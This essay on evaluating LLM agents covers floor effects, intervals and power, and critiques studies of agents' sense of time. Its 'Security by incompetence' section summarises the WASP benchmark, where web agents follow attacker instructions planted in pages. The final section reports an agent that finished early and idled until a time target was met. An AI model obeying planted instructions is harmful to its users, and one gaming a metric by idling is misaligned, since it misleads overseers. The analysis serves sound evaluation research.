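For negotiations, one remedy is to count a deal as a success only if the contract is complete and gives each side more than its 4,500-point outside option. An evaluator can then grade successful contracts on a scale from the random level of about 17,900 points to the maximum of 23,800. An agent that accepts anything would no longer get full marks for closing, and the evaluator could distinguish an agent that closes few deals but finds good contracts from one that can't bargain.

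## Analysing the results and comparing models

With its reasoning mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed 0 of 300 deals without the countdown and 0 of 300 with it. The textbook 95% interval for a success rate p measured over n runs is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0 this interval has zero width, as if 300 failures proved that the model can never close a deal.

Early advice to evaluators, such as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), relied on this kind of formula. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested it on simulated evaluations. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. They recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which uses an adjusted formula. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that the Wilson interval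 performs much better for rates near 0 and 1.

### What 300 failures allow

If the true closure rate were 1%, all 300 negotiations would fail with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. In general, zero successes in n runs are consistent with a true rate of up to roughly 3/n, which is 1% here. The upper limit of the Wilson interval is slightly higher, at 1.3%.

Comparing two such rates is harder. The table shows the effect of the countdown in three ways, each with a 95% interval calculated from the counts that Sehgal and colleagues report. The fourth column is the closure rate without the countdown divided by the rate with it.

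| Configuration | Deals closed out of 300, without and with countdown | Gain in points | Share of score kept without countdown | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 134, 216 | 27 (20 to 35) | 62% (54 to 72) | 3.2 (2.3 to 4.5) |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 12, 97 | 28 (23 to 34) | 12% (7 to 22) | 11.5 (6.1 to 21) |
| GPT-5-mini | 37, 80 | 14 (8 to 21) | 46% (32 to 66) | 2.6 (1.7 to 4.0) |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 94, 95 | 0 (−7 to 8) | 99% (78 to 125) | 1.0 (0.7 to 1.4) |
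| GPT-5 | 3, 10 | 2 (0 to 5) | 30% (8 to 108) | 3.4 (0.9 to 12.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | 0, 0 | 0 (−1.3 to 1.3) | undefined | anything |

The estimates for GPT-5 and Claude look the most precise when expressed in percentage points, but they are the least precise in odds. Claude's true success rates could be 0.001% without the countdown and 0.1% with it, or the other way round, and either pair would produce no successes in either condition about three times in four. The countdown could therefore multiply or divide Claude's odds of success by 100. A reader who saw only "0 points, plus or minus 1.3" would mistake that for a firm finding of no effect.

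### How many runs a small rate needs

The number of runs per condition needed to tell rates p₁ and p₂ apart, with 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, is approximately

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. For 90% against 45%, the bracket is 1.30 + 0.49 = 1.79. Its square, 3.19, divided by 0.45² gives 16 runs. For 2% against 1%, the bracket is only 0.48, but the divisor is 0.01², so the answer is about 2,300.

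When both success rates are low, detecting a halving takes about 47/p₁ runs per condition, which is enough to produce around 47 successes in the favourable condition. GPT-5-mini's 80 deals with the countdown meet this threshold, but GPT-5's ten are far too few.

The formula assumes independent runs. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) illustrates the problem when they aren't, using a model that gives the same answers on every repeat. Ten repeats of each question then add no information, but a test that counts them as new data gives a p-value that shrinks as repeats are added. Agents vary more between repeats, but their runs on the same task still resemble each other.

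*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives each task its own probability of success for a given agent. More attempts per task can make the estimated average over those tasks arbitrarily precise, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about tasks outside the benchmark. All 600 negotiations behind each row of the table used the same seven-term contract, so the intervals apply only to that contract. GPT-5.1-chat-latest was near the floor on the study's only other contract, the animator's, so the size of the effect on a third contract is unknown. Running 30 negotiations on each of ten contracts would have been a better use of 300 runs.

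### Significant and still not diagnosable

Sehgal and colleagues compared ten configurations with and without the countdown. If the countdown had no effect, ten separate tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. They therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold for each test to 0.5%, and five of the ten comparisons met it.

Two of those five are close to the floor in both conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 at medium reasoning went from 0 to 11 deals out of 300, and Qwen3-8B with reasoning on went from 0 to 9. The countdown probably helps both a little, but about 97% of their negotiations failed even when they could see the time, so the test is no evidence that a poor sense of time is what stops them closing deals. The significance of the Qwen3-8B result also depends on a single deal. Under Fisher's exact test, which suits small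 counts, its corrected p-value is 0.04, but it would have been 0.07 with eight deals instead of nine.

A statistically significant result does not show that the agent is competent at baseline or that its score had room to move, so the verdicts below consider both, along with the significance test. "Deficit" here means a shortfall, whatever its cause, in acting on a deadline the agent is told only once.

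| Configuration | Closure, without and with countdown | Corrected test | Failures that the countdown prevented | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7%, 72.0% | passed | 49% | Deficit supported | Closed 97% of deals at 360 seconds with the countdown |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0%, 32.3% | passed | 30% | Deficit supported | Closed at least 98% under turn limits |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3%, 26.7% | passed | 16% | Deficit supported, less firmly | Closed 95 to 98% without the speech delay, but reasoning uses up much of its time |
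| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 31.3%, 31.7% | not passed | under 1% | No effect seen | Score had room to move either way |
| GPT-5 | 1.0%, 3.3% | not passed | 2% | Not diagnosable | Near the floor; too few turns |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3%, 2.7% | not passed | 2% | Not diagnosable | Near the floor; too few turns |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | 0%, 0% | not passed | 0% | Not diagnosable | At the floor |
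| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0%, 3.7% | passed | 4% | Not diagnosable | Near the floor; no competence check |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, highest reasoning | 0%, 1.3% | not passed | 1% | Not diagnosable | Near the floor; no competence check |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0%, 3.0% | passed | 3% | Not diagnosable | Near the floor; too few turns |

GPT-5-mini is the most borderline case. The countdown prevented only 16% of its failures, so whatever deficit it has explains a minority of them. It is still worth including in the comparison because the runs without a speech delay show that it can bargain.

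A model that is "not diagnosable" at the deadlines tested may be diagnosable at longer ones. With the countdown, nine of the 11 deals that Claude closed at medium reasoning came at 360 seconds, the longest deadline tested, as did seven of the nine that Qwen3-8B closed with reasoning enabled. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 each closed eight deals at that deadline. All four models seem to be only starting to score above the floor there, so runs at 480 and 600 seconds might well settle the question.

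A claim that two models differ needs a test of the difference between them, not a comparison of their separate test results. Claude at medium reasoning passed its test and GPT-5.1 didn't, with gains of 3.7 and 2.3 points. But the difference of 1.3 points has an interval from about −1.5 to 4.2, so the results are not evidence that one gained more than the other. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, makes the same point about reading overlapping error bars by eye, and notes that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics.

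The order of testing also matters when comparing many models. Dong and colleagues simulated ten equally good agents and went down the ranking looking for breaks. When they applied a conventional correction to those comparisons alone, they found a false break in 11 to 24% of simulations. Testing all pairs at once kept the rate to between 3 and 6%. They also report that their test could have detected a gap of about 6.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, where neighbours in the top ten were at most 1.4 points apart. Every null result should be reported with the size of the gap the test could have detected.

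### Four ways to compare the size of a deficit

Percentage points suit practical questions, such as how many more deals a countdown would bring, but using them to rank deficits can be misleading when models start from different levels.

A common alternative is to divide each model's score by its own baseline. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) does this for long documents. In its benchmark, models answer questions about a fact hidden in a long text. Each question shares few words with the fact, so a model can't find the answer by matching words. Each model gets a base score on short texts, and its effective length is the longest text on which it reaches 85% of that score.

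Setting each model's pass mark relative to its own base score avoids attributing to length a weakness that already shows on short texts. Some models with lower base scores held up better as the texts grew, which raw scores would have obscured. The drawback is that models face different pass marks. A model with a base score of 98% has to stay above 83%, while one with a base score of 80% only has to stay above 68%. If both score 75% on some longer text, that text is within the second model's effective length but beyond the first's, even though a user would get equally good answers from either.

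*100-LongBench* (2025) turns the same idea into a continuous score, (S − B)/B, where S is the score at a given length and B is the average over short texts. Dividing by B removes the influence of base ability only if a deficit multiplies the success rate, which it may not, and it fails altogether near the floor, so the paper's claim that the score is free of that influence is too strong. In the first table, GPT-5's score without the countdown is 30% of its score with it, compared with 62% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5 therefore appears about twice as dependent on the countdown, but the interval for its 30% runs from 8 to 108%.

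The choice of baseline can also change how models compare. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) studied how much models gain from reasoning step by step. A model asked for a direct answer may reason anyway, which raises its baseline and shrinks its apparent gain. Because only some models do this, the baseline condition is not equivalent across models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning questions, the researchers replaced the requested direct answer with a forced choice from the listed options. This reversed which model gained more in 78 of 378 pairs.

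The third option is a logistic model, which adds up effects in log-odds. Sehgal and colleagues fitted one to 4,195 offers made by GPT-5.1-chat-latest, with the deadline, the countdown and the offer's value to the recipient as predictors. The countdown multiplied the odds that the recipient accepted by 6.4, and each extra 1,000 points of value multiplied them by 2.0. The countdown therefore raised the odds of acceptance about as much as another 2,650 points in the offer. They adjusted the standard errors because offers in the same negotiation are related.

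To compare deficits, a researcher can give each model its own countdown effect. An item response model, the fourth option, extends this to many tasks:

log-odds of success = θ − b − δ·x.

Here θ is the model's general ability, b is the difficulty of the task, x is 1 in the test condition and 0 in the favourable one, and δ is the model's deficit. Some versions also let tasks differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. Values of δ are comparable even if models attempt different tasks, as long as the sets of tasks overlap and the log-odds scale fits. Researchers have to check the fit, because in the negotiation study the scale fitted GPT-4.1 well but did not fit GPT-5.1-chat-latest without the speech delay.

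Neither statistical model can estimate δ for a configuration at the floor. If an agent never succeeds in either condition, the best-fitting θ goes to minus infinity and δ can take any value. Bayesian software will still give a finite estimate, but that estimate comes from the prior. For most agent studies, a sensible default is to report the raw counts for every language model, and to add the gain in points and the odds ratio, both with intervals, for those that pass the competence check. Item response models seem worth the effort only with dozens of tasks and many language models.

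### Keeping only the tasks that a model can solve

Restricting the analysis to tasks that the model solves in the favourable condition is meant to avoid floor effects. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) takes this approach, starting from 399 questions that a Qwen model answered correctly and testing which rewordings make it fail. If tasks are selected on a single run, however, some of the successes may be lucky and not repeat, which can create a false deficit through regression to the mean.

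One can calculate the size of this false deficit from repeated runs. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) had agents diagnose each fault in a set three times. With a weaker model called Luna, the coding agent Codex solved 62%, 69% and 76% of cases on its three passes. Across the methods tested with Luna, 32% to 36% of cases were solved on some passes but not others.

Selecting the cases an agent solved in one pass and measuring it on another creates an apparent drop even if the agent has no deficit. When an agent solves a case once or twice in three passes, two of the six ways to pick one pass for selection and a different one for measurement give a success followed by a failure. So if a share U of all cases is inconsistent, U/3 of all cases will look like losses. Dividing U/3 by the average score gives the apparent drop among the selected cases. For Codex with Luna, that is about 0.34/3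 ÷ 0.69, or 16 points. With Sol, a stronger model, only 7 to 8% of cases were inconsistent, so the false drop would be about 3 points. Selection therefore distorts the comparison between models, which evaluators most need to get right, by making the less consistent model look specially impaired.

Stricter selection of tasks helps. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) retired a task from training once its coding model had solved it on all eight attempts. It later reran 900 of the retired tasks in three groups, whose average scores were between 0.946 and 0.968. A shortfall of about five points is tolerable if the deficit under study is 40 points. But requiring eight successes out of eight leaves only very easy tasks, on which a moderate deficit may not show.

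The same mistake occurs at the floor. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks on all eight of its runs. Two modified agents then solved seven of those tasks at least once, succeeding in ten of 664 runs. The paper does not treat this as a new ability, because an agent that solves a task one time in ten will fail it in all eight runs 43% of the time.

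The cleanest remedy is to set the difficulty using tasks that are excluded from the analysis. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) used a separate pool of tasks to find a difficulty at which each model succeeded 25 to 75% of the time. Chance results in that pool can make the chosen difficulty slightly wrong, but the error affects both conditions of the main experiment equally.

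### Reporting failed checks and null results

Models that fail the competence check should stay in the results table with their raw counts, marked "not diagnosable". Entering their deficit as zero distorts averages and rankings. The average gain from the countdown is 8 points across all ten negotiating configurations, but 18 across the four that can be diagnosed. A ranking from smallest deficit to largest would put Claude with its reasoning off first, as if it had the best sense of time.

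Silently dropping models that score at floor or ceiling is a milder fault, but it still misleads. If ten configurations were tested, four could be judged, and three of those showed a deficit, then "three of four models showed a deficit" and "three of ten" both misdescribe the study. An accurate summary gives all three numbers.

A finding of no effect also needs a bound on how large the effect could be. In an equivalence test, the researcher decides in advance what range of effects is too small to matter, then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside it. (The level is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at 5%.) For Qwen3-8B with its reasoning off, the interval for the countdown's average effect runs from about −6 to +7 points. That rules out an effect of 10 points but not one of 5. Ruling out 5 points would take around 1,500 runs per condition. The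 average combines changes of +6, −12 and +7 points at the three deadlines. Chance could explain these differences, but the countdown may also help at some deadlines and hurt at others.

Equivalence tests are badly misleading at the floor. Claude's two scores of zero pass as equivalent even with a bound of one percentage point, which is far stricter than Qwen3-8B could meet. An equivalence result in percentage points is informative only if the model has first passed the competence check.

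An old baseline can also produce false effects. Sehgal and colleagues ran their follow-up experiments months after the main ones, and some scores had shifted. GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which OpenAI could update under the same name, had closed 32.3% of deals with the countdown but now closed about 23%. They therefore reran both original conditions alongside each new one. This reversed the direction of one result for GPT-5-mini. With a reminder of the total time at every turn, the model closed 16.3% of deals. That was 4 points above its original baseline of 12.3%, but nearly 3 points below the new baseline of 19.0%.

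The company that had served Qwen3-8B no longer offered it. A replacement service didn't reproduce the earlier scores under either condition, so Sehgal and colleagues left those runs out. That was the right decision, because the model behaved differently despite having the same name.

### Security by incompetence

Floor effects can also make a system look safer than it is. A near-zero rate of harmful outcomes is good news only if the agent could have caused the harm and didn't. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested web agents, which operate websites on a user's behalf, against malicious instructions planted in the pages they visit. The researchers describe the result as "security by incompetence", because the agents began to follow those instructions in 16 to 86% of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in only 0 to 17%.

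The benchmark has 84 cases. The counts below come from the published rates for four of the set-ups.

| Agent | Began following the attacker | Achieved the attacker's goal | Achieved the user's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 72 | 14 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 1 | 69 |
| GPT-4o, told to ignore instructions in pages | 14 | 0 | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini, in a different harness | 45 | 0 | 25 |

Neither of the last two agents completed an attack. GPT-4o with the defensive instruction was diverted fairly rarely and usually finished the user's task. GPT-4o-mini was diverted in more than half the cases and finished less than a third of the user's tasks, so it probably failed to complete attacks more because of limited ability than because it resisted them. Zero out of 84 is also consistent with a true rate of about 4%.

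The floor effect also hides the benefit of the defence when only completed attacks are counted. The defensive instruction roughly halved the number of cases in which GPT-4o began to follow the attacker, from 27 to 14, but completed attacks fell only from one to zero, a change too small for any statistical test to detect.

Evtimov and colleagues also ran agents on ordinary web tasks with no attack, and the agents completed only 2 to 21% of them. These tasks were harder than the users' requests in the main test, so they are at best a rough check of competence. A closer check would have the user ask for the same action that the attacker wants, in a sealed copy of the website. An agent that carries out the action nine times out of ten when the user asks, but never when an attacker does, is resisting. If an agent fails in both cases, the test can't show whether it would resist, and the researchers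 should repeat the test with each more capable model, because that model may be able to complete the action.

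## Judging published claims that agents lack a sense of time

Since late 2025, several papers have reported that language-model agents are blind to time, cannot perceive it or cannot respect a deadline. Six questions help a reader judge how much of such a claim the evidence supports. If the answer to any of them is no, the claim may still be true, but the study hasn't shown it.

1. What is the target ability? The scoring rule is a better guide than the title. A "sense of time" can mean working out how long has passed, judging what has gone out of date, meeting a deadline or pacing one's own work, and a model may manage one of these and fail another.
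2. Was there a favourable condition? Timestamps alone may not be enough, because the model still has to work out what follows from them.
3. Did each model pass it? An average across models can hide one that failed.
4. Were scores off both limits? The real floor may be the score for guessing, and a middling total can be the average of a zero and a hundred.
5. Would the ranking of the models survive another scale?
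6. Were the models that failed the check kept apart, or did the researchers average them in with the rest?

The table briefly answers these questions for one experiment from each of five studies. *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* (Marín, 2025) tested whether small models can tell that a deadline has passed. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents look something up again once the old answer is stale. *TIME* (Das, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models react to timestamps in a conversation. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) asked models how long their own tasks take, and *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked similar questions of stronger agents with much longer tasks.

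| Experiment | Target ability | Favourable condition | Every model passed | Scores off both limits | Ranking survives another scale | Failures kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines, small models | Comparing elapsed time with a deadline | None | Not tested | No | Too few items to rank | No |
| Stale information | Deciding when to look again | Partial | No | Close to guessing | Unlikely | No |
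| Timestamps in conversation | Noticing a time cue and showing it | None | Not tested | Not in two of seven categories | Depends on how categories are weighted | No |
| Forecasting one's own runtime | Knowing one's own speed | None | Not tested | Yes | No | No |
| Looking back on one's own runtime | Working out elapsed time without a clock | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the tasks | None failed |

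### When a model always says yes

Marín gave small models, with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters, eight short scenarios and asked whether a deadline could still be met. In one, the rules require a hazardous-materials team to reach a chemical spill within 20 minutes, and the alert went out 25 minutes ago. The right answer was no in the four scenarios where time had run out, including this one, and yes in the other four.

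With conversational prompts, three models answered everything correctly. Two others, Jamba-1.5-mini and RWKV-6, always recommended acting, and Marín concludes that they never check whether there is still time.

A constant answer produces a ceiling on one class of items and a floor on the other. A model that always says yes gets 100% on the scenarios that are still open and 0% on the closed ones, so its overall accuracy equals the share of scenarios that are open. That share is 50% on this test, but with six open scenarios and two closed ones the same model would score 75%. Its overall accuracy therefore depends only on the mix of scenarios, and with one class at the ceiling and the other at the floor, neither class's score can show whether the model noticed the deadline. The remedy is to report the two classes separately. Marín reports accuracy on the closed scenarios, which revealed the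 constant answer.

However, the published overall score for both of these models is 0%, which can't be right if they said yes to everything. To score zero on a balanced test, a model would have to say yes to every closed scenario and no to every open one, which would require distinguishing them perfectly and giving the wrong answer each time. Perhaps the column leaves out the open scenarios. Another model, Mamba-2.8B, scored 45.5%, which no number of right answers out of eight can produce.

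Marín's other main finding is that performance depends heavily on format. When the prompts became more structured, the three perfect scores fell to 75%, 62.5% and 37.5%. Each scenario is worth 12.5 points, so the models got two, three and five scenarios wrong. Even the largest fall, five answers that all changed from right to wrong, has a p-value of about 0.06 on a simple sign test.

The scoring changed along with the prompts, from a flexible search for a yes or no in the first experiment to a strict rule in the second. Every reply also had a limit of 200 tokens. The model whose score fell furthest, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, normally reasons at length before it answers, so it may often have run out of tokens before answering. The token limit would then be an auxiliary demand unrelated to its sense of time.

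The study does not support Marín's broad claim that current architectures cannot reliably learn to respect deadlines from text. Four of the five models that Marín trained on 200 further examples improved, though two of them improved by only one scenario. Marín acknowledges that the test set is small. The study is still a useful warning that some small models recommend action regardless of the time.

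Two extra conditions would resolve much of the remaining uncertainty. The first reverses the question to "Is it too late?", which makes yes the right answer for the closed scenarios. A model biased toward answering yes would then get the closed scenarios right and the open ones wrong, the opposite of its original result. The second condition states that the deadline passed five minutes ago, so the model doesn't have to compare two times. If it still recommends acting, it has a problem with something other than that comparison.

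### Stale information and the habit of calling tools

Cheng and colleagues avoided the item-mix problem. In their dataset, TicToc, an agent looks something up with a tool, and the user later asks a question that the old result could answer. The agent can use that result or call the tool again. They assembled 1,864 conversations, on subjects from stock prices to patent records, and made three versions of each, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged what the agent should do in each version. The researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which the judges clearly agreed.

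The score averages two rates: how often the agent calls the tool when people would, and how often it doesn't call the tool when people wouldn't. An agent that always calls the tool, or never does, scores exactly 50%. Under plain accuracy it would have scored 37% or 63%, depending on which it did.

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. This is not evidence of a deficit, because the models could not know how much time had passed. With a timestamp on every message, the best model still scored below 65%, less than a third of the way from guessing to full agreement with the judges.

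A strong tendency to call the tool, or not to call it, can distort even this better score. Ministral-8B and Llama-3.2-3B called the tool almost every time, which put them near the ceiling on stale cases and near the floor on fresh ones. Two models could each have five times higher odds of calling the tool when the information is stale, yet score very differently. A model with no leaning either way would call it in 69% of stale cases and 31% of fresh ones, and score 69%. A model that calls it in 95% of fresh cases would call it in 99% of stale ones, and score 52%. The ranking of models therefore partly reflects their general tendency to call tools.

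Cheng and colleagues also told the models how much time had passed, with a note such as "2 minutes passed". Most models didn't improve, and the rest gained no more than about four points. Like a countdown, the note is a favourable condition only if the ability being tested is keeping track of time. On that definition, the models failed the check, so the study can't diagnose a deficit. If the ability is acting on elapsed time, the study has no favourable condition.

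The models may also differ from the judges on when it is worth checking again. A general reminder that time had passed had almost no effect, but example rules about when to call the tool considerably improved o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models. Those two could apply the judges' standard once they were told what it was. Qwen3-1.7B had a more basic problem. In 25% of cases, it decided in its written reasoning to answer directly but then called the tool anyway, and these cases account for 61% of its unnecessary calls. Qwen3-32B did this only 2% of the time.

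After further training on TicToc, all five small models that the researchers tried did much better on scenarios left out of the training. Models of that size can therefore learn the task, but the gain could come as easily from learning the judges' standard as from learning to attend to time.

The study lacks a condition that Su and colleagues used for past appointments, in which a note gives the conclusion as well as the dates. Here the note would tell the agent whether the old result still holds. If the agent then called the tool only when necessary, that would show it can do everything except judge whether a result is stale. Without that condition, the study is good evidence that models from 2025 disagreed with people about when to look again, even when they could see the time, but "temporally blind" is a stronger description than that evidence supports.

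### Noticing a gap without mentioning it

Das's benchmark, TIMEBench, has 77 short conversations with timestamps, 11 in each of seven categories. A model writes the last reply to each conversation ten times, and another language model judges whether each reply meets a stated objective. Das tested four sizes of Qwen3, with reasoning on and off. Das also trained versions of each size to reason briefly whenever something in the context seems to have changed.

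The table shows the largest model with its reasoning on, and the trained version of the same model.

| Category | Qwen3-32B | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Using time zones as clues | 92.7% | 81.8% |
| Working out dates and intervals | 60.0% | 63.6% |
| Inferring context from the date | 43.6% | 76.4% |
| Spotting impossible dates | 31.8% | 52.7% |
| Adapting to a deadline | 26.4% | 76.4% |
| Spotting jumps in the flow of time | 3.6% | 44.6% |
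| Noticing gaps between messages | 3.6% | 58.2% |
| Average | 37.4% | 64.8% |

Qwen3-32B's average of 37.4% combines one category near the ceiling with two near the floor, so the average shows neither effect. It also hides a loss on time-zone questions, where training lowered the score by 11 points for this model and by 20 to 28 points for the three smaller models. A benchmark with more time-zone questions would have shown a smaller benefit from the same training.

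The untrained models scored between 0 and 5% on the two lowest rows, across all four sizes and with reasoning on or off. These scores don't prove that the models have no sense of time, because to meet these objectives a model has to show in its reply that it noticed the gap or the jump. A model that noticed and simply answered the question would score zero.

In the category on dates and intervals, the models are asked some of these questions directly. In one conversation the right answer is 475 days, or 474 if the model counts differently, and "over 15 months" is marked wrong. The untrained models scored 25 to 65% in this category. The category uses different conversations, so it is only a rough check of competence, but with these scores it is hard to believe that the models can't work out a gap at all, and they seem mostly not to mention it unprompted.

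Das trained the models in stages. Teaching Qwen3-32B the format, with timestamps and short notes of reasoning, left its score on gaps at 3.6%. Training on conversations that contained gaps raised the score to 59%, so an unfamiliar format wasn't the obstacle. It remains unclear whether the model learned to notice gaps or to write about them, since mentioning the time in its reasoning is enough to meet the objective.

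To help separate inability from lack of inclination, researchers could give the untrained models the same conversations with an added instruction to mention anything about the timing that matters. If the score on gaps rose from 4% to 60%, the models had lacked the inclination. If it stayed near zero, a second version could state the gap in words.

Das gives strong evidence for the main claim, that the training changes behaviour on this benchmark. Das also remarks that standard models treat a reply after two seconds and one after two weeks as equivalent, but the study shows this only for what the models write.

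### Errors in estimated durations

Garikaparthi asked GPT-5, GPT-4o and two small open models how many seconds each of 68 tasks would take them, then timed the tasks and divided each estimate by the actual time. An estimate of 60 seconds for a task that takes 10 seconds gives a ratio of 6.

This kind of measure doesn't hit a floor when the agent fails its task. An agent that never succeeds still runs for some length of time, and its estimate of that time can be too high, too low or about right. A ratio of 6 between the estimated and actual times can therefore still rise to 12 or drop to 1.

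Failed runs can also mislead. Garikaparthi gave the models six longer tasks with tools, such as building a web page, and GPT-4o completed only two. The other four ran for between 609 and 616 seconds, which looks like a time limit. GPT-4o afterwards estimated that they had taken between 1 and 5% of that time. For the two tasks it finished, its estimates were too high by factors of only 1.2 and 2.5. When a model gets stuck, it is estimating the length of something other than the task it was asked to carry out, and Garikaparthi doesn't separate failed runs from completed ones.

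A model's runtime can also change while its estimate stays the same. When GPT-5 used more reasoning effort, its median ratio fell from 7.8 to 3.8. Garikaparthi points out that the model took longer and so came closer to its usual guess, which is not a gain in self-knowledge. Rounding also limits accuracy on short tasks. A model that answers in whole minutes can't get closer than a factor of three on a task that takes 20 seconds.

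The headline finding, that models overestimate by four to seven times, holds for GPT-5, with a median ratio of 6.1, and roughly for GPT-4o at 3.6. The median for the two open models was below 1, meaning that they guessed too low. The ranking of the four also depends on the measure:

| Model | Median ratio of estimate to actual time | Correlation with actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
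| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |

Qwen3-8B is the best and GPT-5 the worst by the first measure, but GPT-5 is the best by the second. GPT-5 is better at distinguishing long tasks from short ones, but the overall scale of its estimates is wrong.

Garikaparthi then asked which of two tasks would take longer. The models were right almost every time on random pairs, a ceiling effect, so Garikaparthi selected 26 hard pairs. In 11 of these, the task that looks harder takes less time, and GPT-5 got only two of the 11 right. That is below chance (p = 0.033), but if all four tested models were guessing, at least one would score this badly about 12% of the time. Several pairs were also nearly tied, such as 8.3 seconds against 8.4. Judging duration by apparent difficulty works well on ordinary pairs but fails on pairs chosen to defeat that rule. Plotting accuracy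 against the difference in duration would be fairer than testing only the two extremes.

The study had no favourable condition, such as one that told each model how long it had taken on similar tasks. As Garikaparthi notes, the models had no information about their own speed, and a person who had never seen a clock or their own past times would presumably struggle too. In a small trial that partly filled this gap, GPT-5 was told how wrong it had been on one task. Its average overestimate then fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times, but the second set of tasks was different from the first. The study supports the advice not to build a schedule on a model's unaided guesses, but it doesn't show that the models would be unable to estimate well if given the relevant facts.

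### From the forum report to AgentTime

*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, a 2026 forum report, examined the same question in Claude Code and Codex, the harnesses in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's models write software. Claude Fable 5 overestimated its runtime by a factor of about three, and GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of about seven.

The report also separately analyzes the 260 runs, out of about 470, that scored at least 95%. The forecasts for these runs were still too high, by factors of 3.1 and 9.9, so failure can't have caused the overestimates. Sol's higher figure may only mean that the successful runs included more short tasks, on which the forecasts were worst. When a commenter objected that earlier papers had found much the same, the author replied that the tasks in Garikaparthi's study mostly took less than a few minutes.

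An earlier experiment in the report shows how an estimate can be right by coincidence. Two older models had to rebuild programs from their compiled versions. Claude Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 took 17.5, but both tended to guess about an hour and a half. Opus 4.8 therefore looked well calibrated, while GPT-5.5's guesses looked four times too high. Plotting forecasts against runtimes on logarithmic scales can expose this kind of coincidence. The slope is 0 if an agent always makes the same guess and 1 if its forecasts grow in proportion to runtime. The slopes were 0.24 and 0.19, so neither model could tell a long job from a short one.

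The forecasts look much better in the full paper, which followed in October 2026 with 222 tasks and newer models. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found slopes of 0.89 for Fable 5.1 and Sol and 1.12 for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 and Astra overestimated by only 1.3 and 1.4 times on average, though a typical single forecast still missed by a factor of 2.6 to 2.9. Sol overestimated about threefold. The forum report's title reasonably summarized the earlier models' forecasts but would be too sweeping for the newer models' forecasts.

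The paper's experiment on looking back comes closest to passing all six questions. The researchers asked each agent how long it had spent on finished runs of 23 tasks. In the favourable condition, where agents could call a tool that gave the elapsed time, all three were almost exactly right. They stayed fairly close with only the ordinary tools, with no tools, and with a copy of the transcript. When the researchers removed the timestamps and other cues from the transcript, Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and the other two agents' errors grew to about 2.6.

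This is good evidence that the agents infer elapsed time from their transcripts and have little other information about it. Two details weaken this evidence slightly. The last condition removed the models' hidden reasoning along with the time cues, so removing only one of them would be a cleaner test. The ranking also depends on the tasks. Without the ten science questions, the errors were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra, so Sol is no longer the worst.

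### Working for as long as somebody asks

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also told agents to work on a task for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%.

Fable's 4% on-time rate is close to the floor, so using it to compare harnesses would be misleading. The researchers ran Fable in Claude Code and Codex on the same 98 combinations of task and requested time. It was on time in five runs in Claude Code and one in Codex, but it responded slightly more to the requested time in Codex. The slope of its runtime against the requested time, which is 0 for an agent that ignores the request, was 0.07 in Claude Code and 0.23 in Codex. Fable still missed the narrow target in almost every run, so the researchers sensibly based their comparison on the slope.

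It is unclear whether Fable is unable to keep to a time limit. It could call a clock, and it reported elapsed time accurately when it had the tool. In one run, it had 75 seconds to answer a chemistry question. It thought for ten minutes, checked the clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. It seems to start counting from its first look at the clock. Showing it the time elapsed since the task began, from the start of the task like the countdown in the negotiation study, would test whether this fully explains the overrun.

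Fable may also stop when it thinks the work is done. Its slope was 0.77 on open-ended tasks, where there is always more to improve, and 0.16 on the rest. So it is well established that Fable doesn't follow requests about time, but we don't yet know why. A high score can also mislead, because an agent can meet the time target by doing nothing until then. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up.

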